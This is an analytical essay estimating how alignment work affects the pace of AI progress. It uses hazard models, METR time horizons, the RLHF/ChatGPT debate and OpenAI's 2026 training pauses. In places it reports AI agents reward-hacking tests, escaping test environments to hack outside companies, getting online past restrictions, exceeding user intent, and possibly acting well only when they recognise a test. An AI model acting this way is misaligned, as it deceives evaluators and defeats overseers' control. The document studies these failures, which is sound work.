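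Economists often divide credit in such cases by averaging over the possible orders in which the improvements could be made, which attributes 46% of the gain to alignment here. That is a reasonable way to share credit, but the acceleration effect depends on what would have happened without the alignment work. If capability had improved anyway, the success rate would have been 48% instead of 72%, so the relevant figure is 24 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the capability work added 27 points. Estimates of this kind can't be added together, because their sum, 51 points, is more than the total gain.

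### Comparing a model with and without a technique

The cleanest experiment is to train one base model with and without a particular technique and compare the results. To compare techniques, AI companies can state the gain as a "compute multiplier". A technique with a multiplier of 2 improves a model as much as doubling its training compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes overall capability as "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by all the compute multipliers researchers have found.

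This unit also converts to time. Suppose an alignment technique raises a model's success rate from 40% to 50%, and that without it the developer would need 1.5 times as much compute to reach 50%. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the technique brings the 50% success rate forward by about two months. RLHF is the obvious technique to measure this way.

The multiplier depends heavily on the tasks, though. A method that stops an agent from faking test results might help a lot on tasks with weak tests and not at all on tasks where faking is impossible. We also can't learn much about alignment research as a whole by removing one technique, since a developer who lost it would rely more on others. Some failures may have no multiplier. If a larger model cheats as often as a smaller one, no amount of computing will make up for the missing technique.

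Companies have also compared whole agent systems with the models they run on. eWeek (2026), a technology news site, describes one such test of Leni, an agent system for businesses. Leni scored 11 percentage points higher than its underlying model on a spreadsheet benchmark and about 15 points higher on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Most of the gain came from the software around the model, from routing tasks to suitable models, and from specialist models. Extra checks on the work added only 1.5 points by themselves. Checking isn't alignment training, but it deals with the similar problem of bad work that looks finished. The result comes from a single author's test of one system, and the value of checking probably depends on what the rest of the system gets wrong.

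### Sorting failures by cause

Another approach is to read failed runs and record why each one failed. In the toy example, the agent at first fails 70 tasks out of 100. On 30 it only lacks the skill, on 20 it only misbehaves, and on 20 it has both problems. If an analyst records one cause for each run, alignment's share of the failures can range from 29% to 57%, depending on how the last 20 are classified. Fixing the misbehaviour alone would turn only 20 of the failures into successes, because the agent would still lack the skill for the rest.

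In real runs, an early failure can also hide later ones. An agent that gets stuck in the first ten minutes never reaches the point where it might have faked its results. Alignment failures should therefore look rare in weak agents and become more visible as skill improves, even if the agents' tendency to misbehave stays the same.

Many failures are also hard to classify as failures of capability or alignment, such as the o1 runs that ended because the model gave up too early. Mittal found that in 21% of runs the agent at least once wrote output that the program running it could not read as a valid action, and that this happened more often on longer tasks. This looks like a capability failure, but it is also a failure to follow instructions, and training models to follow instructions is a main aim of RLHF.

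Mittal's data allow a rough check on how far scale alone reduces errors. Among the open models, which ranged from about 1 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the correlation between per-step reliability and the logarithm of size was 0.36, so size accounts for about 13% of the variation. The other 87% includes differences between tasks and differences between developers in training data and method, so it can't all be credited to alignment. The models are also old, and the tasks are synthetic.

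### Do alignment scores just measure capability?

If capable models score well on alignment tests simply because they are capable, then much of what looks like alignment progress would have arrived anyway. Ren and colleagues tested this in 2024. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score. The score is the weighted sum that best captures how the models' results differ, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by this score agreed with their rankings on safety benchmarks.

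Ren and colleagues used two tests of alignment with human preferences. In MT-Bench, an AI judge grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and in Chatbot Arena, users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The rank correlation between scores and capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, and the correlations with training compute were almost the same. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the alignment tests look much like capability benchmarks themselves. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

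Among base models, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants, the correlation between capability and MT-Bench scores was still 0.64, and some of the best base models beat many chat models. This is good evidence that capability alone raises such scores. The correlations among chat models are harder to interpret because companies that can afford the most computing can also afford the most alignment training, and both could raise a model's rank. Squaring these correlations suggests that capability accounts for about 62% of the variation in rank on MT-Bench and 39% on Chatbot Arena, but some of the rest is noise.

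The more serious limitation is that these tests reward answers that people like. They don't show whether an agent fakes a test result or admits it skipped a step. The best models in the study were also far weaker than those of late 2026, and few would have been much use as agents.

### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

A more recent study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), looks at behaviour closer to what matters for delegation. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times. The paper uses "reliability" for several qualities that it measures separately from how often the agent succeeds.

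One of these is consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time can differ in consistency. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.36 for consistency, while one that always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1. A user can learn which tasks to give the second agent. The other qualities are robustness, such as coping with a reworded instruction, and predictability, which is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

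Accuracy rose fast over those 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where tasks are more structured, and barely at all on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

Improvement varied widely between measures. Calibration, which is whether an agent that claims to be 80% sure is right 80% of the time, improved noticeably, and recent models broke far fewer of the rules in the customer service tasks. Both fit the definition of alignment progress fairly well, since they concern honest reporting and doing what the user wants. Rabanser and colleagues think the uneven pattern suggests that developers trained for these qualities on purpose. If so, alignment work achieved something that general progress didn't, because general progress hardly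 improved consistency over the same period. Rabanser and colleagues left rule-breaking out of the overall score because an average would hide rare but severe violations, so the slow overall trend doesn't include one of the areas that improved most.

Agents have not become reliably better at telling their own successes from their failures. They improved at this on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every result and is right 70% of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check. Better calibration therefore saves less checking time than it might seem to.

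Some of the agents' apparent dishonesty came from errors in the benchmark. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the study used only the other 26. On the full set, agents that confidently solved a faulty task looked overconfident because the answer key was wrong. Predictability improved for almost all agents once the faulty tasks were removed.

### Scoring the same runs in different ways

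Time horizons allow a more direct test, because METR can score the same runs under different rules, as it did in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallowed, instead of solving the task. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

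The table shows Sol's 50% horizon under three treatments of these runs. The last column is an illustrative conversion using a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | Apparent gain over standard scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | None |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 9.5 months |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Over 16 months |

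Stopping Sol from cheating would probably be worth between zero and nine and a half months, a range too wide to be much use. The higher estimate of 16 months counts the runs in which Sol cheated as successes, which assumes that it would have solved every one of those tasks honestly. Leaving those runs out gives nine and a half months. This assumes, roughly, that Sol would have solved those tasks as often as others of the same length, but a model probably cheats more when it is stuck. If Sol would have failed them all, the gain would be zero.

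The 270-hour figure is less remarkable than it looks, because it may mean only that about half of Sol's failures on long tasks involve cheating. Suppose Sol completes no very long task honestly and cheats in half of its attempts. If the cheating runs count as successes, its measured success rate is 50% however long the task is, so its 50% horizon has no upper limit.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. The 95% interval runs from 5 to 40 hours for the standard score and from 13 to 11,400 hours when the runs are left out, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks unreliable. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, which favours the lower end of the range. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly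 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had measured in February.

Cheating also depends on how people word the task, as METR acknowledges. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week student project on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. Clearer instructions didn't help, but an instruction with more detail about the situation cut reward hacking to 3 runs out of 10. Ten runs is a very small sample, but if wording makes that much difference, users could get some of the benefit of alignment progress without new research.

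METR's tasks may also understate how much cheating matters in other work. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR changed or removed some tasks when it enlarged its task set in January, in some cases because they were easy to reward-hack. Nobody has closed the loopholes in ordinary office work this way.

### When the tests pass but the work isn't good enough

Automatic tests can also pass unacceptable work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, and an agent passes if its fix gets through the project's tests. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, would have turned down roughly half of the passing fixes by recent agents.

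In a toy calculation, an agent passes the tests half the time on tasks of a given length, and maintainers accept half of the passing fixes. Its real success rate at that length is then 25%. If the hazard of failure is constant over a task, its 50% horizon by the maintainers' standard would be half its horizon by the tests, which puts it one doubling, or 3.6 months, behind. If maintainers also reject half of the passing fixes for the shortest tasks, the agent doesn't reach 50% at any length, so it has no 50% horizon by their standard.

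Some of the gap between test results and people's judgment comes from misalignment, but how much is unclear. An agent may write a clumsy fix because it doesn't know the project's conventions, which is a lack of capability. It may also have learned in training that only passing the tests matters, which is misalignment. The tests overstate what agents can do by less than the rejections suggest, because maintainers also turn down plenty of work by people. METR adds that feedback from people, or more work on getting the best out of the agents, could improve the results.

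The gap could grow as developers train more on tasks that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on several measures sped up around the 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which developers trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

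### A hazard in two parts

Alignment's share of the failures is unlikely to stay the same as agents improve. A simple model shows why. Suppose that the hazard rate has a capability part, c, and an alignment part, a, and that an agent can fail from either cause at any moment. With constant hazards:

50% horizon = 0.69 ÷ (c + a)

Suppose an agent starts with a capability part of 0.9 per hour and an alignment part of 0.1 per hour (both numbers are invented). The table shows what happens if the capability part halves every 3.6 months while the alignment part stays the same. The last column shows how long capability progress alone would take to match a one-off halving of the alignment part.

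| Halvings of the capability part | Capability part, per hour | Alignment's share of the hazard | 50% horizon | Time saved by halving the alignment part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10% | 42 minutes | 0.3 months |
| 1 | 0.45 | 18% | 1.3 hours | 0.6 months |
| 2 | 0.23 | 31% | 2.1 hours | 1.3 months |
| 3 | 0.11 | 47% | 3.3 hours | 3.1 months |
| 4 | 0.06 | 64% | 4.4 hours | 11.4 months |
| 5 | 0.03 | 78% | 5.4 hours | Capability alone never catches up |

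At first, halving the alignment part brings a given level of reliability forward by only about nine days, and a developer would do better to put the effort into capability. But each halving of the capability part achieves less than the one before. The first lengthens the horizon by 82% and the fifth by only 22%. While the alignment part stays at 0.1, the horizon can never pass 0.69 ÷ 0.1, or about 6.9 hours, however skilled the agent becomes. After five halvings of the capability part, halving the alignment part would raise the horizon to 8.9 hours, above that limit.

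If agents follow this pattern, estimates from past data will understate the future effect of alignment work. Someone who measured how much alignment work sped up the deployment of 2024's weak agents would find a gain of a few days, and might wrongly assume that the gain would stay that small.

Alignment's share of the gain depends on the order in which the improvements are counted here too. If the capability and alignment parts both halve at the start, the horizon doubles. Alignment accounts for 7% of that doubling if counted first and 14% if counted second.

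The figures can't apply to METR's tasks, where the best horizons have passed 24 hours. If the hazard is constant, a 24-hour horizon means a total hazard of about 0.03 per hour, so the part from alignment failures that METR detects must be lower than that. Either that part was always small on these tasks, or it has fallen. It could still be much larger on jobs where nobody has closed the loopholes.

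Automated research may be one such job. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, a blog post, argues that alignment work will be a major part of building AI researchers because research is hard to evaluate, which gives an AI many ways to exploit the evaluation. According to the post, an AI researcher caught trying to deceive its evaluators would be useless. If that is right, companies could have very skilled AI researchers that they couldn't use until alignment improved. The post offers no measurements. Anthropic's agents already do a large share of its research under supervision, so the limit is evidently not absolute.

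### What capability gains do to the alignment part

The model's weakest assumption is that the alignment part stays constant while capability improves. More skilled agents might misbehave less, for example because they better understand what the user wants, or more, because finding a loophole takes skill. The table varies this assumption, using the same starting figures.

| Effect of each capability halving on the alignment part | Alignment's share after four halvings | 50% horizon after four halvings | 50% horizon after eight halvings |
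|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 10% | 11 hours | 177 hours |
| Cuts it by 25% | 36% | 7.9 hours | 51 hours |
| Leaves it unchanged | 64% | 4.4 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Raises it by 25% | 81% | 2.3 hours | 1.2 hours |

If capability gains halve the alignment part as well, alignment work never becomes more important than it was at the start. If they cut it by only a quarter, alignment still comes to dominate, but later. If capability gains increase the alignment part, the agent's horizon peaks at a little over two hours and then shrinks, even though the agent keeps getting more skilled.

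Rabanser and colleagues provide the best evidence that the part of the gain that comes from alignment work falls. The most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules in the customer service tasks. But the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, often because of an arithmetic mistake, which better capability would reduce. An AI judge also decided what counted as a violation. And the most capable models are recent ones that have had more alignment training, so the pattern doesn't show that they broke fewer rules because they were more capable.

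The evidence that it can rise comes from OpenAI's own models. Sol's record cheating rate is one example. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take or attempt actions beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though it still did so rarely. These differences may reflect a change in OpenAI's training more than an effect of skill, but they show that a newer model can behave worse than the one it replaces.

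Greater capability probably reduces some kinds of misbehavior and increases others, and which effect is larger may depend on the job. A more skilled agent makes fewer careless violations in customer service, where the rules are explicit, but finds more ways to fool the program that scores a long software task. Alignment work's share of the gain would then shrink in customer service and grow in software tasks, and a single estimate for all agents would hide this difference.

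A measured fall in misbehaviour is also hard to trust. METR finds it mildly reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was so visible, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A November METR note by Girit, Hariharan and Shor gives some support to this worry. They had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its alignment part would be low when measured and higher at work. METR's scoring also counts undetected cheating as success, so a model that learned to hide its cheating would get a longer horizon, and analysts would probably credit the gain to capability.

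## How much did RLHF and ChatGPT speed things up?

People have tried harder to estimate RLHF's effect on the pace of AI, in days and weeks, than that of any other alignment technique. The main estimates come from an online argument in early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, between Paul Christiano, who had led much of OpenAI's early work on RLHF, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Both said they were guessing. They were also estimating the effect on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, which isn't the same as when agents get a given amount of autonomy.

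### From safety project to product

Christiano began writing about training AI on human judgments in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017. Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to take the actions they rated highly. Christiano expected simple versions of this to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But most researchers thought human ratings would be too expensive for even the simple version, so few took an interest in how it might fail. Christiano wanted a working version partly so that people would start on the fixes.

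The first project, in 2017, went surprisingly well. A prototype with language models that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team that got RLHF working on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its main language model from 2020, only to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, was a version of GPT-3 tuned with human feedback. The paper's 20 authors, listed in the notes of TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, included Christiano and Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's team. According to *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short comment from the time, a tuned model with 1.3 billion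 parameters performed as well as one with 175 billion.

In a toy calculation, RLHF was equivalent to a little over two years of growth in effective compute, assuming that a model 135 times smaller takes 135 times less computing to train and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. But this compares RLHF with no tuning. Companies could also train a model on examples of good answers, so the effect of RLHF is only what it added to such methods.

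### Christiano's case for a small effect

In January 2023 Christiano argued that work on RLHF had done little to speed up AI. He said that imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good examples, worked nearly as well, and that other quick fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He also said that fixing these problems had little effect on companies' earnings at the time. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought this also made it more certain that someone would develop it.

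Christiano also argued more generally that the capability progress safety researchers cause by accident should normally be a small part of the total, because they are a small share of the people in the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra person adds less when many are already at work. The details of a particular case could show otherwise.

Applying this to 2017 through 2020, Christiano guessed that he was among the hundred people who had sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten. He estimated that he had increased progress over the period by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

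Christiano thought that even a successful delay would have been partly temporary. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and spending would have jumped once they noticed their mistake. He expected this catch-up to cancel most of the benefit of waiting.

### Turning $10 billion into weeks

Habryka found this hard to reconcile with the success of ChatGPT, which he thought differed from GPT-3 in almost nothing except RLHF. He argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, advancing AI capabilities about as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. He also said that nobody else had made such a product in the year and a half since GPT-3. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which makes the lack of rivals stronger evidence for his view but also left more time for the underlying models to improve.

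Christiano at first thought $10 billion was far too much to credit to ChatGPT, because adding the credit due to GPT-3, Google's decisions and the existence of OpenAI would give a total many times the actual variation in AI investment. He later took back part of this objection, because independent effects partly cancel. If a hundred independent events each raise or lower a year's investment by $10 billion, the total typically moves by only about $100 billion, which is $10 billion times the square root of 100.

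Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what companies such as Google spent internally, and guessed that it could vary by about 50% from year to year. If the success of products explained half of that variation, it could move investment by $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of this. Habryka thought this share was reasonable for the most successful AI product so far. After the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, Habryka raised the estimate of its impact by half.

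Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure under this broad definition of investment, and it came to 2% to 5% of the total. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He also guessed that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Christiano didn't show the calculation, but a toy version gives similar figures. An extra 2% to 5% of a year's spending equals 1 to 2.6 weeks of spending. Progress probably rises by a smaller percentage than spending, since skilled people are scarce. If 10% more money buys 4% more progress, the gain is 0.4 to 1 week. If instead investment doubles every year and stays permanently 2% to 5% above its old path, it reaches any given level 1.5 to 3.7 weeks early.

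Habryka answered that the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building AGI. That raises the estimated speedup from 1 to 2 weeks to 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and so estimated 8 to 16 weeks in total. On this reconstruction, around half of the estimate comes from unlikely but large effects, for which neither side had any data.

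The total for AI investment is also doubtful. Another commenter estimated that $50 billion of new spending at a single large technology company would mean hiring about 55,000 people, when such companies employ 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter thought $50 billion across the major companies was more likely. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 20% of the total, and the same toy calculation gives a speedup of about four weeks from one year of that spending. But if the total was that small, it is harder to believe that one product added $10 billion.

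Later in 2023, a participant in a separate discussion guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Another participant objected that releasing a product some months early brings advanced AI forward by less than that, because the leading companies already had enough money to keep working at nearly full speed. An earlier ChatGPT brought investment forward if investors respond to how long the excitement has lasted, but if they respond to what AI can visibly do, its date hardly mattered as long as GPT-4 came out when it did. The objector thought the actual effect was somewhere between these two cases.

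GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement without ChatGPT, as Christiano thought probable, then ChatGPT brought the wave of investment forward by at most 15 weeks. It would have brought AGI forward by less, because much of the research was going on anyway. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks could therefore be right only if ChatGPT had some further effect, such as starting a race that permanently raised spending.

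| Who guessed | What the guess leaves out of history | How much sooner AGI or similar AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | 2% to 5% of AI investment | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT, including its effect on the race | 8 to 16 weeks |
| A critic of Anthropic | Anthropic | 3 to 5 months |

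### How much of ChatGPT's success was RLHF?

These figures are for ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts only for the part of the speedup that other training couldn't have produced. Habryka attributed at least half of the speedup to RLHF, which would be four to eight weeks or more. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations, which would make RLHF's share close to zero. They therefore disagreed more about RLHF's effect than about ChatGPT's.

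OpenAI had sold two models that differed roughly in whether they were trained with full RLHF. It trained text-davinci-002 on example answers and on the model's own answers that reviewers had rated highest. For text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, it used full RLHF, in which a second model predicts people's ratings. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better.

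The comparison could overstate RLHF's effect, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data or made other improvements in text-davinci-003. But text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, so if all training on human ratings counts as RLHF, the comparison misses much of its effect.

Average quality may also be the wrong comparison. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on the bad ones. Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, seemed to support this. Soon after Microsoft released it in February 2023, it was insulting and threatening some users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method after RLHF produced a product that wasn't economically viable.

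Others thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself in a way that neither text-davinci-002 nor an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA did, though Google had not used RLHF on LaMDA either. Gwern pointed out that some users were trying to plant material in Bing's search results to steer Sydney, a kind of attack that ordinary benchmarks don't include. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. Sydney is therefore good evidence that a capable model can make a poor product, but it does little to show that only RLHF could have fixed Sydney's problems.

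The chat window, rather than RLHF, may explain ChatGPT's popularity. ChatGPT was free and open to anyone, whereas OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to developers. One commenter noted that developers already had access to a GPT-3.5 model that followed instructions, and it had not taken off. But another commenter, who had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and got unimpressive results, found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day it came out. Text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, came out only a few days before ChatGPT, so nobody can tell how popular an RLHF model would have become without the chat window.

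### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano never doubted that someone would eventually develop RLHF. He also thought that John Schulman, the reinforcement learning specialist whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, would have built it or something equally good regardless. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at companies without such links to Christiano, and knew of none apart from Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI.

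Three weeks after Christiano's essay, Conjecture, an AI safety company, published a fuller reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that markets become efficient only when many informed people compete, and that before ChatGPT there were few researchers at the frontier and little commercial pressure on them. An idea that seemed obvious to one group could therefore go unused for years. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around the game AI Dungeon. Once the idea was widely known, companies trained their models to do it.

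Conjecture also argued that a small early gain has large later effects, because progress is roughly exponential until a line of research stops yielding results. This is true of capability, but a one-off gain brings every later milestone forward by the same few weeks unless it also speeds up later progress, for instance by attracting investment.

The strongest part of the reply is that if every alignment researcher reasoned as Christiano did, the small effects would quickly add up. Their combined effect could even be larger than the sum of the individual effects. Suppose one team is about to publish a method in June, a second would publish it in July, and nobody else would for another year. Without the first team the method arrives a month late, and without the second it arrives on time. Without either, it arrives a year late, even though each team can truthfully say that it made a month's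 difference at most.

Replaceability also applies to the benefits of RLHF research. Habryka complained that people had defended the research by saying it would happen anyway, while also saying it was valuable because it might not. Christiano answered that most science mainly makes things happen sooner. On that view, the question is whether getting alignment research a few weeks earlier is worth getting AI a few weeks earlier.

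### What has come out since

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months just before ChatGPT came out. He said the company was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. This supports Christiano's view that the technology would have arrived without ChatGPT, since a second company already had something similar. But Anthropic was the company Habryka had set aside, and it chose not to go first. Its delay shows that a company able to release a chatbot may hold it back, which makes it harder to assume that another would have released one immediately if OpenAI had not.

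Christiano's general argument, that safety researchers account for a small share of progress, looks weaker now. In a conversation Anthropic published among its co-founders, Amodei recalls that OpenAI scaled up language models because the earlier ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Another co-founder adds that Amodei's safety team did the scaling work partly because forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. *What just happened?*, a retrospective on the past decade, claims more broadly that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing the frontier at the three leading AGI companies.

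Christiano partly conceded this point in 2023, saying that the stronger case against safety researchers was their part in training language models, not RLHF. If their interest in alignment brought GPT-3 forward by even a few months, that probably mattered more than RLHF's effect on ChatGPT. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased total investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT did. But any such speedup came from alignment researchers and only indirectly from alignment progress, because making a model larger doesn't by itself make it better aligned. Counting it could raise an estimate of the speedup from weeks to months without any change in RLHF's own effect.

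Commercial demand for training on feedback has since grown as Christiano expected, and companies now routinely train their agents with reinforcement learning. This makes it plausible that someone would have developed RLHF by now anyway. It doesn't show how much later that would have happened, because every company that adopted the method after 2022 could copy ChatGPT.

### From chatbots to agents

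Similar work on agents could have a larger or smaller effect than these estimates. People can judge most chatbot answers in seconds and ignore the bad ones, so a chatbot can succeed while it is still often wrong. An agent that misreports an hour's work does its user much more harm, so better behaviour should matter more when people decide whether to use one.

The alternatives to alignment work may also be worse for agents than for chatbots. Christiano's low estimate depends on imitation learning being nearly as good as RLHF. Recording a skilled person doing a two-day task is much harder than writing out a good conversation, so developers rely more on reinforcement learning against automatic tests, which can teach an agent to cheat. If the work that stops the cheating has no easy substitute, it should have a larger effect than RLHF did in 2022.

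However, much of ChatGPT's impact came from surprise. Christiano thought it went viral because people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved, and a surprise on that scale can happen only once. Investors and companies in late 2026 already expect agents to improve, so a more honest agent is unlikely to set off a second race between Google and Microsoft.

Alignment work is also less neglected now. When Christiano started, a team could be years ahead of anyone else. Several companies are now likely to be working on the same failure at once, so one team may bring a fix forward by only weeks, even if the fix matters far more than RLHF did.

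## How much time have alignment failures cost developers?

The estimates for RLHF and ChatGPT depend on guesses about what would have happened without them. Pauses provide firmer evidence, because a company that stops training after its agents misbehave often says roughly how long it stopped. The work would have continued if the agents had behaved, so the length of a pause roughly measures the time that better alignment would have saved. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026 because its agents misbehaved, for a total of about 25 days.

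### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked outside companies, including the AI startup Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which runs software in sealed-off environments. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

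On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot while trying to answer a research question. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI planned to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

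| When | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| July–August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | 2 weeks |
| July–August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days |
| September | The run in which the agent got online | Abandoned, with a fresh run planned |

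News reports are a poor guide to how long a pause lasted. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on 24 October, the day after OpenAI described its new defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Dating the end of the second pause from that story would make the pause 34 days long, three times its actual length.

### Costs that outlast a pause

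The 25 days leave out the hold on OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. On 18 August the run was still on hold while staff used smaller experiments to gather evidence that the models were aligned, and according to The Rundown AI it was still on hold on 26 August. If the hold began on 20 July, it had lasted 37 days by then. The hold could matter more than the two-week pause if the next generation of agents depends on this run, or hardly at all if the run wasn't due to start until September.

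A pause also delays development by more than its length if the work can't resume where it stopped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI would not resume training the model that got online in September, and planned a fresh run with additional alignment improvements. If the abandoned run was three weeks old, repeating it would add about three weeks to the 11-day pause.

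The new safeguards also use computing power on a continuing basis. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for its stronger models, and it estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In a toy calculation, suppose that monitoring adds 20% to all the computing behind AI progress, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. The developer then reaches any given level of capability about a month later, a delay slightly longer than the two pauses combined. If only half of the computing needs monitoring, the delay is about two weeks. Better alignment would recover this time only if the company trusted its models enough to monitor them less.

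OpenAI has also added checks that could delay work even when nothing has gone wrong. It now reviews a model before staff use it and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers could prepare much of this documentation while training continues, so the delay might be small, but it would apply to every run.

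### Where the computing power went

A developer that pauses work on one model can use some of its chips for others. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required Astra work to move to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

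These figures imply that Astra-class models' share of the total fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers also told OpenAI that they had found other uses for the computing power they could no longer devote to Astra.

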